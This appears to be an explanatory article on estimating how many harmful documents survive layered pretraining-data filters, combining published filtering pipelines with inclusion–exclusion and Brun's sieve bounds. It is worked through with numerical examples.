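# How much harmful training data can survive several overlapping filters: sieve bounds and dependent errors

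## What is being counted when harmful documents pass through several filters?

Pretraining data filtering is the removal of unwanted text from the material on which a developer first trains a language model. This material, the pretraining corpus, is a very large collection of documents, and the model learns by predicting the next piece of text in them. Much of the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law or explosives comes from this corpus, so a developer who wants the model to lack some dangerous kind of knowledge can try to remove the relevant documents before training starts. Many developers run more than one filter. Each filter misses some harmful documents, and the amount of harmful text left at the end depends on how often the filters miss the same ones.

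Mathematicians faced a simpler version of this problem long ago. To find the primes up to some limit, they struck out the multiples of 2, then those of 3, 5 and so on. Many numbers, such as 30, are struck out more than once, so adding up the strikes overcounts the integers removed. Sieve theory, the branch of number theory that grew out of this procedure, bounds how many numbers remain without working through every overlap. Its modern form dates to Viggo Brun's work in 1915. We need to decide what to count before asking whether such bounds apply to documents.

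### Corpus, filter, survivor

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), some of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Modern corpora contain at least hundreds of millions of documents (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). No team of people can read that much, so software sorts the documents.

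A filter here is any procedure that decides whether to flag a document. It may be a list of forbidden keywords, a comparison of a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files (hash-matching), or a classifier, a model trained to tell one kind of text from another. OpenAI names all three among the measures it may use against illegal content. A classifier normally gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for flagging it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones, so the same classifier at two thresholds counts as two different filters.

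A harmful document is one that the developer wants to exclude from the training data under a stated definition of harm. Chen and colleagues targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while O'Brien and colleagues targeted biological knowledge that serves as a proxy for the ability to build a biological weapon. A manual on nerve agents is harmful under the first definition and probably not under the second. Every rate below therefore depends on the definition of harm used.

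A filter's catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful documents that it flags. Its miss rate is the share that it does not flag. The joint miss rate of a group of filters is the share of harmful documents that none of them flags. A survivor is a harmful document that is still in the corpus after all the filtering.

All these rates are fractions of the harmful documents, not of the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 100,000 harmful ones. A single filter with a 5% miss rate lets 5,000 of them through. The model still trains on those 5,000 documents, even though they make up only 0.005% of the original corpus.

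### Any-flag removal and escalation

Two filters can work together in two quite different ways, and the survivors differ accordingly.

Under any-flag removal, the developer deletes a document if at least one filter flags it. The harmful documents that survive are those every filter misses, and their share of all harmful documents is the joint miss rate. Adding a filter can reduce the number of survivors but cannot increase it. Each added filter also flags some harmless documents by mistake, and the developer deletes those too.

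Under escalation, a document that one filter flags goes on to the next, and the developer deletes it only if every stage flags it. The survivors are the harmful documents that at least one stage misses. If the first stage misses ten harmful documents out of a hundred, those ten stay in the corpus whatever the second stage does, and the second stage may release more. Adding a stage therefore never reduces the number of survivors. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the equivalent rule for medical tests: a protocol requiring every test to be positive never has a higher catch rate than any single test in it.

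Escalation can still be useful, although it does not raise the catch rate. A first stage that uses little compute can leave far fewer documents for a more compute-intensive second stage to check, and the second stage can clear harmless documents that the first flagged by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues sent documents containing enough blocked keywords to a trained classifier, and they note that further escalation stages can improve precision, the share of removed documents that really belong to the target.

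The rule for removing documents is separate from whether the filters run one after another. A developer can run filter A over the corpus, delete what it flags, and then run filter B over what is left. This is any-flag removal, because a flag from either filter is enough to delete a document. Böttcher and colleagues make the same distinction for testing patients. Giving tests in series uses fewer tests and doesn't change the combined catch rate, provided the rule for combining the results stays the same.

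### Counting with overlaps

Under any-flag removal, the number of survivors is the total number of harmful documents minus the number that at least one filter catches. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful documents, filter A catches 80, filter B catches 70, and 60 are caught by both. Adding 80 and 70 counts those 60 twice, so the two filters together catch 80 + 70 − 60 = 90 documents, and 10 survive.

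A third filter, C, catches 60 documents. Filter A also catches 50 of these, B catches 45, and both A and B catch 40. The three filters' individual catches sum to 210. Subtracting the pairwise overlaps (60 + 50 + 45 = 155) leaves 55, which is too low because each of the 40 documents that all three filters catch has been added three times and subtracted three times. Adding those 40 back gives 95, so five documents survive.

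This procedure is inclusion–exclusion. Call the number of harmful documents caught by all of some k chosen filters an overlap of order k, and write Sₖ for the sum of all overlaps of that order. S₁ is then the sum of the individual catches, S₂ the sum over pairs, and so on. With H harmful documents and n filters,

survivors = H − S₁ + S₂ − S₃ + … ± Sₙ.

*Notes on Inclusion-Exclusion and Indicator Functions* contains a short proof. For each document, let a be 1 if filter A catches it and 0 if not, and define b and c in the same way. The product (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) is 1 if the document survives all three filters and 0 otherwise. It expands to 1 − (a + b + c) + (ab + ac + bc) − abc, where ab is 1 exactly when both A and B catch the document. Summing this expression over all harmful documents gives the formula.

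The identity is exact for any filters, regardless of how they work or whether their mistakes are related. But the number of overlaps it needs grows quickly, from 7 for three filters (counting the individual catches) to 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Brun showed that such a sum can be cut short and still give valid bounds.

### The tempting multiplication

A common shortcut is to ignore the overlaps and multiply the filters' miss rates. If one filter misses 10% of harmful documents and another misses 5%, the estimated share that passes both is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this calculation as the basis of layered defences in general, provided that the layers fail independently.

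The chance that every filter fails depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

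Filters are independent if, among harmful documents, the joint miss rate of any group of filters equals the product of their individual miss rates. The definition is restricted to harmful documents because two competent filters will agree about most of a corpus, passing cake recipes and flagging bomb manuals, and that agreement is harmless. The concern is that a harmful document missed by one filter may be more likely than other harmful documents to get past the next.

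People often assume for convenience that the filters' errors are independent. Böttcher and colleagues assume independence in most of their own derivations. They say the assumption is common in medicine because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers do not usually report how their tests depend on one another. They add that real test results may well be correlated.

### Two filters whose mistakes are related

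With two filters, a single number repairs the multiplication. Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates, and record each filter's result on a harmful document as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two records is the joint miss rate minus m₁·m₂. The standard deviation of a record that equals 1 with frequency m is √(m(1 − m)). The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives

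joint miss rate = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to cases where two language models both accept the same false claim. The first term comes from multiplication, and the second corrects for shared mistakes.

For miss rates of 5% and 10%, the square root is about 0.065. With ρ = 0.3, the correction is about 2 percentage points, which raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to about 2.5%. In the corpus with 100,000 harmful documents, roughly 2,500 would survive, instead of the 500 expected from multiplying the miss rates. A correlation of 0.3 is not unusual, at least for language models. Gorbett and colleagues report average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.42 between pairs of models judging the same claims, depending on how they extract the verdict and which models they pair.

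The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, here 5%, because any document that both filters miss is also one that the better filter misses. This limits ρ to about 0.69 for these two filters. At that maximum, the weaker filter misses every document that the better one misses, though a reader used to correlations that run up to 1 could take 0.69 for a strong but partial overlap.

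| Error correlation ρ | Survivors, any-flag removal | Survivors, escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 10% |

*Two filters with miss rates of 5% and 10%. Percentages are shares of the harmful documents.*

The escalation column is the sum of the two miss rates minus the joint miss rate, so documents missed by both stages count once. When the filters tend to miss the same documents, more harmful documents survive any-flag removal and fewer survive escalation. Even in its best case, though, escalation leaves twice as many survivors as any-flag removal does in its worst case.

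A stool test for bowel cancer provides a real example of total overlap. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines data from patients who took the test twice, with either positive result counting as a positive. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. If the second test had the same catch rate and its errors were independent of the first's, the pair should catch 99%; with ρ = 0.5, it should catch 94.5%. In the data, the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, so the pair caught 90%, the same as the first test alone. The observed correlation was 0.67, the highest possible given the miss rates in that sample. Ten cancers is a very small sample, and one would most expect shared failures when the same test is repeated. Still, assuming independence overestimated the pair's catch rate in this sample,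 and the first test's results alone could not have revealed that.

### Three filters

With a third filter, correlations between pairs no longer determine how many harmful documents survive. This main difficulty already appears in an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose a document is removed if any of three filters flags it, each filter misses 10% of harmful documents, and each pair jointly misses 3%.

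Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.1% survivors, or one harmful document in a thousand. The pairs show that independence fails, since it would make each pair's joint miss rate 1% and the actual figure is three times that (ρ is about 0.22). How many documents survive all three filters is another question. Out of 1,000 harmful documents, each filter catches 900 and each pair has 830 catches in common, so inclusion–exclusion gives

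survivors = 1,000 − 2,700 + 2,490 − T = 790 − T,

where T is the number of documents that all three filters catch. The miss rates and the pairs leave T open. If T is 789, one document survives, as multiplication suggested. If T is 760, thirty survive. Both values are compatible with everything known about the filters one at a time and two at a time.

A value in between can easily arise. Suppose that eight in nine harmful documents are plainly worded, and each filter misses 5% of them. The remaining ninth are disguised, perhaps by jargon or an unusual language, and each filter misses half of them. Suppose also that the filters err independently within each kind. Then each filter misses 10% overall and each pair misses 3%, as in the three-filter case, and all three together miss 1.4%. That is fourteen times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three miss rates. This can happen even if the filters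 share no code or training data, because the same documents are hard for all of them.

A developer rarely knows which of these situations holds. Individual miss rates are the easiest to estimate. It may also be possible to estimate the overlaps between a few pairs of filters, but the overlaps among larger groups are usually unknown. What upper bound on the number of survivors can anyone guarantee without knowing ρ and the higher overlaps?

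## How do developers filter pretraining data in layers?

Any guarantee about how much harmful data survives requires measuring the filters' miss rates and preferably some of their overlaps. Two research teams have described their harmful-data filters in enough detail to show which of these numbers developers collect. O'Brien and colleagues combined a keyword list with a trained classifier to remove biological knowledge. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared several filters for weapons information, tried two of them in combination with a third, and chose to use one filter alone.

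### A blocklist with a classifier behind it

O'Brien and colleagues took their examples of harmful documents from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Its makers had sorted papers from the medical database PubMed into 24,453 that contain such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. In practice, the pipeline treats a document as harmful if it resembles the first group.

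The main pretraining phase used about 410 million English web documents. A shorter final phase, called annealing, used 89 million more, with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and question-and-answer text. Much of this material came from DCLM, a web dataset whose makers had already filtered it for quality, so the biological filter ran on text that had passed several others.

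The first stage is a blocklist. The team used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to go through 15,231 of the harmful papers and extract scientific keywords that rarely occur in general text. They then used the same model to check whether each keyword pointed to biological risk on its own. Finally, they kept only the terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in harmful papers, which left 6,178. Many are narrow, such as the names of virus strains and laboratory reagents, but the list also includes "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which often appear in ordinary medical writing.

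A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further filtering. This applied to 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents. How the rest are handled depends on the variant.

The strong variant has a single stage, which deletes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak variant uses escalation during annealing, sending documents with listed terms to a classifier and deleting only those that the classifier also flags. The variant with fewer stages is the stronger filter because the second stage can only release documents that the first stage flagged.

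To build the classifier, the team further trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them harmful. The WMDP examples were nearly all scientific papers, whereas a web corpus also contains news, lecture notes and exam questions. The team therefore had another model rewrite each harmful paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. Many documents are too long for ModernBERT to read at once, so the classifier scores them in chunks. It flags the whole document if any chunk's score exceeds the threshold, so a long document has more chances to be flagged.

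O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, choosing to err on the side of removing too much. The score estimates the probability that the text is unsafe, so the classifier clears a document only if no chunk scores above about 1%. Even at this threshold, it cleared nearly half of the annealing documents that the blocklist sent it. At a threshold of 0.5, it cleared almost four in five.

| Variant | Main pretraining phase | Annealing phase |
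|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone: 8.42% | Blocklist alone: 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist alone: 8.42% | Escalation, threshold 0.0105: 4.96% |
| Extra weak | Escalation, threshold 0.5: 0.94% | Escalation, threshold 0.5: 2.02% |

*Share of documents removed in each phase under three variants of the blocklist and classifier pipeline.*

The team also trained a model with escalation at the 0.0105 threshold in both phases. Building and running that pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as the training itself, compared with 0.61% for the weak variant in the table. About half of the 0.83% went to generating the rewritten papers, and less than a third to running the classifier over the corpus.

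Escalation saved compute because the classifier read fewer than one document in ten, but the saving was small relative to training. If the flagged documents were of typical length, running the classifier over the entire corpus would have used just under 3% of training compute, and a smaller share for a larger model trained on the same data. Any-flag removal with the same two filters would therefore have required a manageable amount of compute. It would have left fewer harmful documents in the corpus, but the developer would have had to delete everything the blocklist flagged, plus whatever the classifier flagged in the rest of the corpus.

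### What does the blocklist's 98% measure?

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on documents they had not used to build it. On the WMDP papers and their rewrites, its recall was 98.02% and precision was 58.28%. When they added the web documents labeled by Llama, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44.02%.

Under escalation, the 2% of harmful documents that the blocklist misses never reach the classifier, so they stay in the corpus along with any that the classifier misses. If the classifier missed 5% of the harmful documents that reached it, 6.9% of all harmful documents would survive the two stages. The 5% is only an illustration, because the team's description of how they built the classifier includes its training settings and threshold but not its recall.

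The second test adds no evidence about recall, even though it includes ordinary web pages and recall stays high. All of its web documents came from the set that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of them. The published counts fit this exactly. The first test contains 9,782 harmful documents, of which the blocklist misses about 194. Adding 1,027 harmful web documents with no further misses raises recall from 98.02% to 98.21%.

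The remaining test used scientific papers and rewrites of them, drawn from the same collection that supplied the keywords. The 98% is probably a good estimate for documents of that kind. These tests could not detect harmful web pages that describe the same material without using two of the listed terms, so they don't measure how many such pages there are. O'Brien and colleagues list the narrow range of their labelled documents as a limitation and warn that classifiers trained on them may do worse on other kinds of text. Since the two stages learned from the same papers, both could miss an unusual kind of harmful document.

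### Anthropic's six candidates

Chen and colleagues began by building six classifiers that differ widely in method and cost.

Two of the classifiers use a constitution, Anthropic's term for a written description of the content that counts as harmful. For one, the team trained a small language model on labelled examples. For the other, they gave the instructions directly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Another two use holdout loss, which compares how well an ordinary language model and one specialised in harmful text predict the same document. If the specialised model does much better, the document probably resembles harmful text. The team specialised the model through further training for one classifier and by putting harmful documents in its prompt for the other. The fifth classifier, FastText, learns from short word sequences and otherwise ignores word order. The sixth, Named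 Entities, measures how densely a document mentions names from a fixed list associated with weapons.

String matching against a list of names needs the least computation. FastText needs orders of magnitude less than the small language model, and the methods that rely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet need far more. Anthropic considered Sonnet too computationally intensive to run over an entire pretraining corpus.

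The team had no labelled documents for comparing the candidates, so they generated some. For the harmless documents, they had one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, they had another version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse, answer questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. Named Entities had no score because its list covers only part of the target.

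F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it cannot be turned back into a miss rate. A classifier with an F1 of 0.94 might catch every harmful document and make all its mistakes on harmless ones. It might also have perfect precision and miss 11% of the harmful documents. For a score of 0.96, the corresponding range is from 0 to nearly 8%. The classifier with the higher F1 could therefore have the higher miss rate. A miss rate also belongs to one threshold, and the team later tried a range of thresholds for the actual filtering and chose 0.939. (This is not comparable with the 0.0105 in the biological pipeline, because two classifiers trained in different ways may spread their scores quite differently.)

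They also read samples of the documents that the classifiers had flagged and found that these contained the information they wanted to remove. This checks the classifiers' precision, but it cannot reveal documents the classifiers missed, because the samples included only flagged documents.

The prompted classifier had the best F1, but it used Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues therefore built on the small fine-tuned classifier and compared three arrangements. The first used it alone. The second added Named Entities for "parallel flagging", which appears to mean removing any document that either method flagged. The third added the prompted classifier as a second step, presumably so that Sonnet would read only what the first step had flagged. Adding Named Entities did not consistently improve the trade-off between removing weapons knowledge and keeping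 ordinary science, and the two-step version did worse than the fine-tuned classifier alone. They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

They suspect that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones used for the F1 scores. If so, the 0.96 and 0.94 have the same weakness as the blocklist's 98%, because all three were measured on test documents unlike much of the corpus.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

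Both pipelines keep or delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. One text in their training set is about water-saving agriculture and mentions E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter aimed at medical content must keep or delete the entire text, while a token filter can remove a few words.

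Their experiments treat medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a neighbouring one worth keeping. They use medical knowledge as a stand-in because small models learn enough of it for researchers to measure the effect of filtering. The filter can handle a flagged token in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the token as context for later words but is not trained to predict it. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces the token with a neutral placeholder so that the model never reads it.

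Labelling individual tokens is the hard part, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features with describable meanings, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then counted neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, and repeated this step until it added no more tokens. The second rule lets the labels cover a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", where a keyword rule would find only the last word.

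Running that procedure over a whole corpus would cost too much, so the researchers trained a smaller token-level classifier to reproduce the labels. Its F1 on web text was 0.894. A document-level classifier built on the same underlying model scored 0.941, but the two scores are for different tasks, so they don't show which filter is better. In models trained on the filtered data, token filtering suppressed medical knowledge as much as document filtering did and reduced biology knowledge less.

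When filters remove tokens instead of documents, a survivor is a harmful token that every filter misses. Inclusion–exclusion still applies, but a token miss rate is harder to interpret. A filter that misses 10% of harmful tokens may leave one passage in ten untouched, or it may leave a tenth of the words in every passage. The untouched passages would be much more useful to anyone trying to learn from the text. The first case is probably closer to what happens, because the classifier judges each token from its context and its misses are therefore likely to come in runs.

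### The price in harmless text

Under any-flag removal, a developer can keep adding filters to reduce the number of harmful documents that survive, but the loss of harmless text limits how many filters are practical. A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it flags. If three filters each have a rate of 2%, the developer loses 2% of harmless documents when all three flag the same ones, 5.9% when their mistakes are independent, and 6% when no two filters flag the same one. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 100,000 of them harmful, the developer would delete roughly two to six million harmless documents while trying to remove the harmful ones.

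When filters flag many of the same documents, they discard fewer harmless documents in total, but more harmful ones survive. Adding a very similar second filter therefore discards few additional harmless documents but also removes little additional harmful data.

Filters for text quality can overlap far more than they would if they were independent. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that a filter for English leaves 28.2% of a sample of Common Crawl, a filter against repetitive text leaves 45.3%, and one that requires common English words such as "the" and "with" leaves 50.4%. If the three were independent, together they would leave 6.4%. A recipe that contains all three, along with other similar filters, leaves 13%, about twice as much. This is partly because a page in Japanese, for example, fails both the English filter and the common-word filter.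 The full recipe for DCLM then removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, which brings the remainder down to 2.1%.

Some of the lost text would have been useful. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models did better when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample than on any of its five filtered versions. Quality filters delete far more text than a filter for weapons knowledge does, so the result does not apply directly to one, but it is evidence against assuming that text removed by mistake was mostly worthless.

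For harmful-data filters, the loss is smaller overall but falls heavily on neighbouring subjects. The blocklist's precision and recall on the WMDP papers imply that it flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in that test, many of which were general biology papers. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did the most damage in chemistry and biology. To limit such damage, O'Brien and colleagues refilled their annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, keeping the amount of scientific text roughly constant.

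The precision figures of 44% and 58% also understate the loss of harmless documents, because harmful documents made up more than a third of each test collection and are much rarer in a web corpus. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If 1% of the pretraining documents were harmful, at most 12% of the flagged documents could have been harmful. If only 0.1% were harmful, that maximum would fall to 1.2%. Recall doesn't depend on the number of harmless documents, which is one reason to state filter performance as a miss rate.

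Whether another filter is worth adding depends on what else the developer could do with the same loss of harmless text. A developer willing to lose 6% of it could run three filters that each remove 2%, or run only the best of the three at a lower threshold that removes 6%. Under any-flag removal, adding a filter can never increase the number of survivors, so comparing survivors before and after can't show that the filter was a poor choice. Chen and colleagues made the fairer comparison by varying the threshold for each arrangement and measuring how much ordinary science it preserved for a given loss of weapons knowledge. By that measure, the extra filter with the list of names was not worth adding.

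Rathi and Radford lowered the thresholds of a single filter until it covered as much as half of all tokens. More aggressive filtering removed medical text faster than other text, so the overall tradeoff could still be favorable for large models, but performance on the subjects they wanted to keep also fell.

### What developers disclose in late 2026

Outside research papers, developers disclose little about their filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed what frontier developers had said about filtering harmful data. They found several mentions but no precise details of what the companies had removed, how they had removed it, how much they had removed or how they had judged the result. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, a co-author of the survey paper, as saying that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "are incredibly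 secretive". She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. In the article's most specific disclosure, OpenAI wrote that it had reused filters from an earlier model to filter its open-weight model's pretraining data for hazardous biological knowledge. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.

The more recent descriptions from the same two companies are no more precise. In the training-data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that the data went through its processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information. Elsewhere in the card, it attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of the pretraining data but does not describe what changed. OpenAI gives slightly more detail in its separate training summary for the European Union, where it writes that it filtered public datasets for quality and safety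 and removed duplicates before training. For illegal content, the EU form requests only a general description, and OpenAI lists measures it may use without saying which ones it used or how it combined them.

The June 2026 system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* similarly states that the company used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". This description does not show what the classification was for, or whether Anthropic uses the filter that its researchers described in 2025.

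Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs now use basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from Google and OpenAI. But none of the descriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic includes a miss rate, the share of documents removed for safety, or the overlap between two filters.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking abilities of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company removed cybersecurity-related data from the training corpus and from the environments in which the model practises tasks. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters. This partly fills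 one of the gaps from 2025, because outsiders can see how the developer judged the result. However, the test measures the finished model, and the same 9.5-point drop could follow from a filter that missed many harmful documents or from one that missed few, depending on how much the model can learn from what is left.

A developer that uses escalation would have difficulty working out how much its filters' misses overlap, even from its internal records. The second filter processes only what the first has flagged, so the records contain no second-filter result for documents the first missed. Measuring the joint miss rate requires running both filters over the same set of known harmful documents. The two research teams could have done this on their test collections for at least some pairs of filters, but they published results for each filter separately. A developer that wants to bound the amount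 of surviving harmful data from figures like these has individual miss rates, measured on somewhat unrepresentative documents, and few if any of the higher terms in the inclusion–exclusion sum.

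## How does Brun's sieve bound what many overlapping rules leave behind?

A developer who has measured individual miss rates and a few pairwise overlaps knows only the first terms of the inclusion–exclusion sum. The Norwegian mathematician Brun derived his bounds from a partial sum like this. His rules tested whether integers were divisible by primes. These rules are easier to study than document filters because division gives the number of integers that any group of them catches, and a computer can compare each bound with the true count.

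### Legendre's exact formula

The sieve of Eratosthenes, which dates from about 200 BC, finds primes by striking out multiples. To find the primes up to x, it is enough to strike out the multiples of the primes up to √x, because every composite number up to x has a prime factor no larger than √x. For x = 100, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Striking out their multiples, including the four primes themselves, leaves 22 numbers, namely 1 and the 21 primes from 11 to 97. Vaughan (2025) works through the table in *Math 571 Chapter 4 The Selberg Sieve* and finds 25 primes up to 100, which are those 21 and the four used for sieving.

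A formula that Kontorovich (2011), in *Lecture Notes*, credits to Adrien-Marie Legendre in 1808 counts the survivors without listing them. An integer is a multiple of both 2 and 3 exactly when it is a multiple of 6, so the overlap of those two rules is the number of multiples of 6. More generally, take any group of primes and let d be their product. The integers that all of these primes divide are the multiples of d. Up to x there are ⌊x/d⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. Inclusion–exclusion then gives

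survivors = Σ μ(d)·⌊x/d⌋,

where d runs over all products of distinct primes up to √x, starting with d = 1. The sign μ(d) is +1 if d has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

The number of terms doubles with each added prime. Sieving the integers up to 100 takes 16 terms. Sieving up to a million uses the 168 primes below 1,000 and so takes about 3.7 × 10⁵⁰ terms. Almost all of these are zero because d is larger than a million, so a program can skip them. However, the formula still does not show how the count grows with x, because the effect of the rounding varies irregularly with d.

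An obvious remedy is to drop the rounding and use x/d. The sum then collapses into a product,

x·(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5)…,

with one factor for each prime up to √x. This is the multiplication of miss rates again, because the rule for a prime p misses a share 1 − 1/p of the integers. For the integers up to 100 it gives 22.9, close to the true 22. But dropping the rounding can change each term by almost 1, and nothing guarantees that the changes cancel. With n primes they could add up to nearly 2ⁿ. As Skau (2019), in *A century of Brun's sieve*, points out, that is far larger than the number of primes the formula is supposed to count.

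The product is also wrong in practice, even for large x. Kontorovich compares it with the prime number theorem, by which the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x when x is large (log is the natural logarithm throughout). As x grows, the product's overestimate tends to about 12%. For the integers up to a million, the product gives about 81,000 survivors, and the true number is 78,331.

Large groups of primes cause the discrepancy. Once their product d exceeds x, no integer up to x is a multiple of d, but the estimate still includes a small positive overlap, x/d. Each error is tiny, but there are astronomically many of them, and they don't cancel completely. Among the integers up to a million, divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 are almost exactly independent, but we can infer very little from this about divisibility by larger groups of the 168 primes.

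### Stopping the sum early

Skau describes two changes that Brun made to Legendre's method. One was to sieve only by primes up to some limit z well below √x. The survivors then include some composite numbers. For example, sieving the integers up to 211 by only 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves 49 numbers, five of which are composite (121, 143, 169, 187 and 209). The sieve can still give an upper bound on the number of primes, because every prime above z survives.

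Brun's other change was to stop the alternating sum before the end. Write S₀ for the number of elements at the start and Sₖ, as before, for the sum of all overlaps of order k. The sum up to truncation level m is

Tₘ = S₀ − S₁ + S₂ − … ± Sₘ.

Tₘ is an upper bound on the number of survivors if m is even, when the last term is added, and a lower bound if m is odd, when the last term is subtracted.

Historians disagree about how much of this was new with Brun. *Brun's sieve* (2009) credits Jean Merlin with the first serious attempt to go beyond Eratosthenes. Merlin died in the First World War, and Jacques Hadamard prepared one of his two surviving manuscripts for publication. Vaughan attributes the truncation to Merlin and its development to Brun, while Skau presents it as Brun's idea. *Brun's 1920 Theorem on Goldbach's Conjecture* (Farrugia, 2018) shows that Brun took from Merlin the method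 of sieving two sequences at once, which Brun needed for problems about pairs of numbers.

### Why the truncated sum is a bound

The proof follows a single element through the sum. Suppose that exactly t of the rules catch it, with t at least 1. It adds 1 to S₀ and t to S₁. It adds C(t, 2) to S₂, where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of t, because it lies in the overlap of every pair of rules that catch it. In general it adds C(t, k) to Sₖ. Its total effect on Tₘ is

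1 − t + C(t, 2) − … ± C(t, m) = (−1)ᵐ·C(t − 1, m).

The equality comes from Pascal's triangle, in which each entry is the sum of the two above it: C(t, k) = C(t − 1, k − 1) + C(t − 1, k). If we split every term on the left this way, each part appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, except the last, C(t − 1, m).

The rules for 2, 3 and 5 all catch the number 30, so t = 3 and it should count as 0. At level 0 it counts as 1, at level 1 as 1 − 3 = −2, at level 2 as −2 + 3 = 1, and at level 3 as 1 − 1 = 0. It stays at 0 at every higher level. The values 1, −2, 1, 0 are C(2, m) with alternating signs.

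An element that no rule catches appears only in S₀, so it counts as 1 at every level. Adding up all the elements gives

Tₘ = survivors + (−1)ᵐ·Σ C(t − 1, m),

where the sum runs over all caught elements and t is the number of rules that catch each one. Since C(t − 1, m) is never negative, the sign of the error depends only on whether m is even or odd. This proves that Tₘ is a bound. It also gives the exact size of the error: at an even level, the upper bound exceeds the true number of survivors by Σ C(t − 1, m).

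Only elements that more than m rules catch add to this excess. A single element that ten rules catch adds 36 to the upper bound at level 2 and 126 at level 4, so a higher truncation level does not always give a better bound. The bounds improve steadily only after m passes about half the largest number of rules that catch any one element.

### The integers up to 100

Of the integers up to 100, 50 are multiples of 2, 33 of 3, 20 of 5 and 14 of 7. These individual catches add up to 117. The six pairs of primes have overlaps of 16, 10, 7, 6, 4 and 2, a total of 45. The overlaps among three primes are 3 for multiples of 30, 2 for multiples of 42, 1 for multiples of 70 and 0 for multiples of 105. No number up to 100 is a multiple of all four.

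| Truncation level | Change to the sum | Tₘ | Compared with the 22 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | Upper bound, 78 too high |
| 1 | −117 | −17 | Lower bound, 39 too low |
| 2 | +45 | 28 | Upper bound, 6 too high |
| 3 | −6 | 22 | Exact |
| 4 | 0 | 22 | Exact |

*Truncated inclusion–exclusion for the integers up to 100, sieved by 2, 3, 5 and 7.*

The excess formula accounts for every error in the table. Of the 78 caught numbers, 45 are caught by exactly one rule, 27 by two, and 6 by three (30, 42, 60, 70, 84 and 90). At level 0, the sum counts all 78 as survivors. At level 1, each number caught by two rules makes the sum 1 too low, and each caught by three makes it 2 too low, so the shortfall is 27 + 12 = 39. At level 2, only the six numbers caught by three rules are still miscounted, and each adds 1 too many to the sum.

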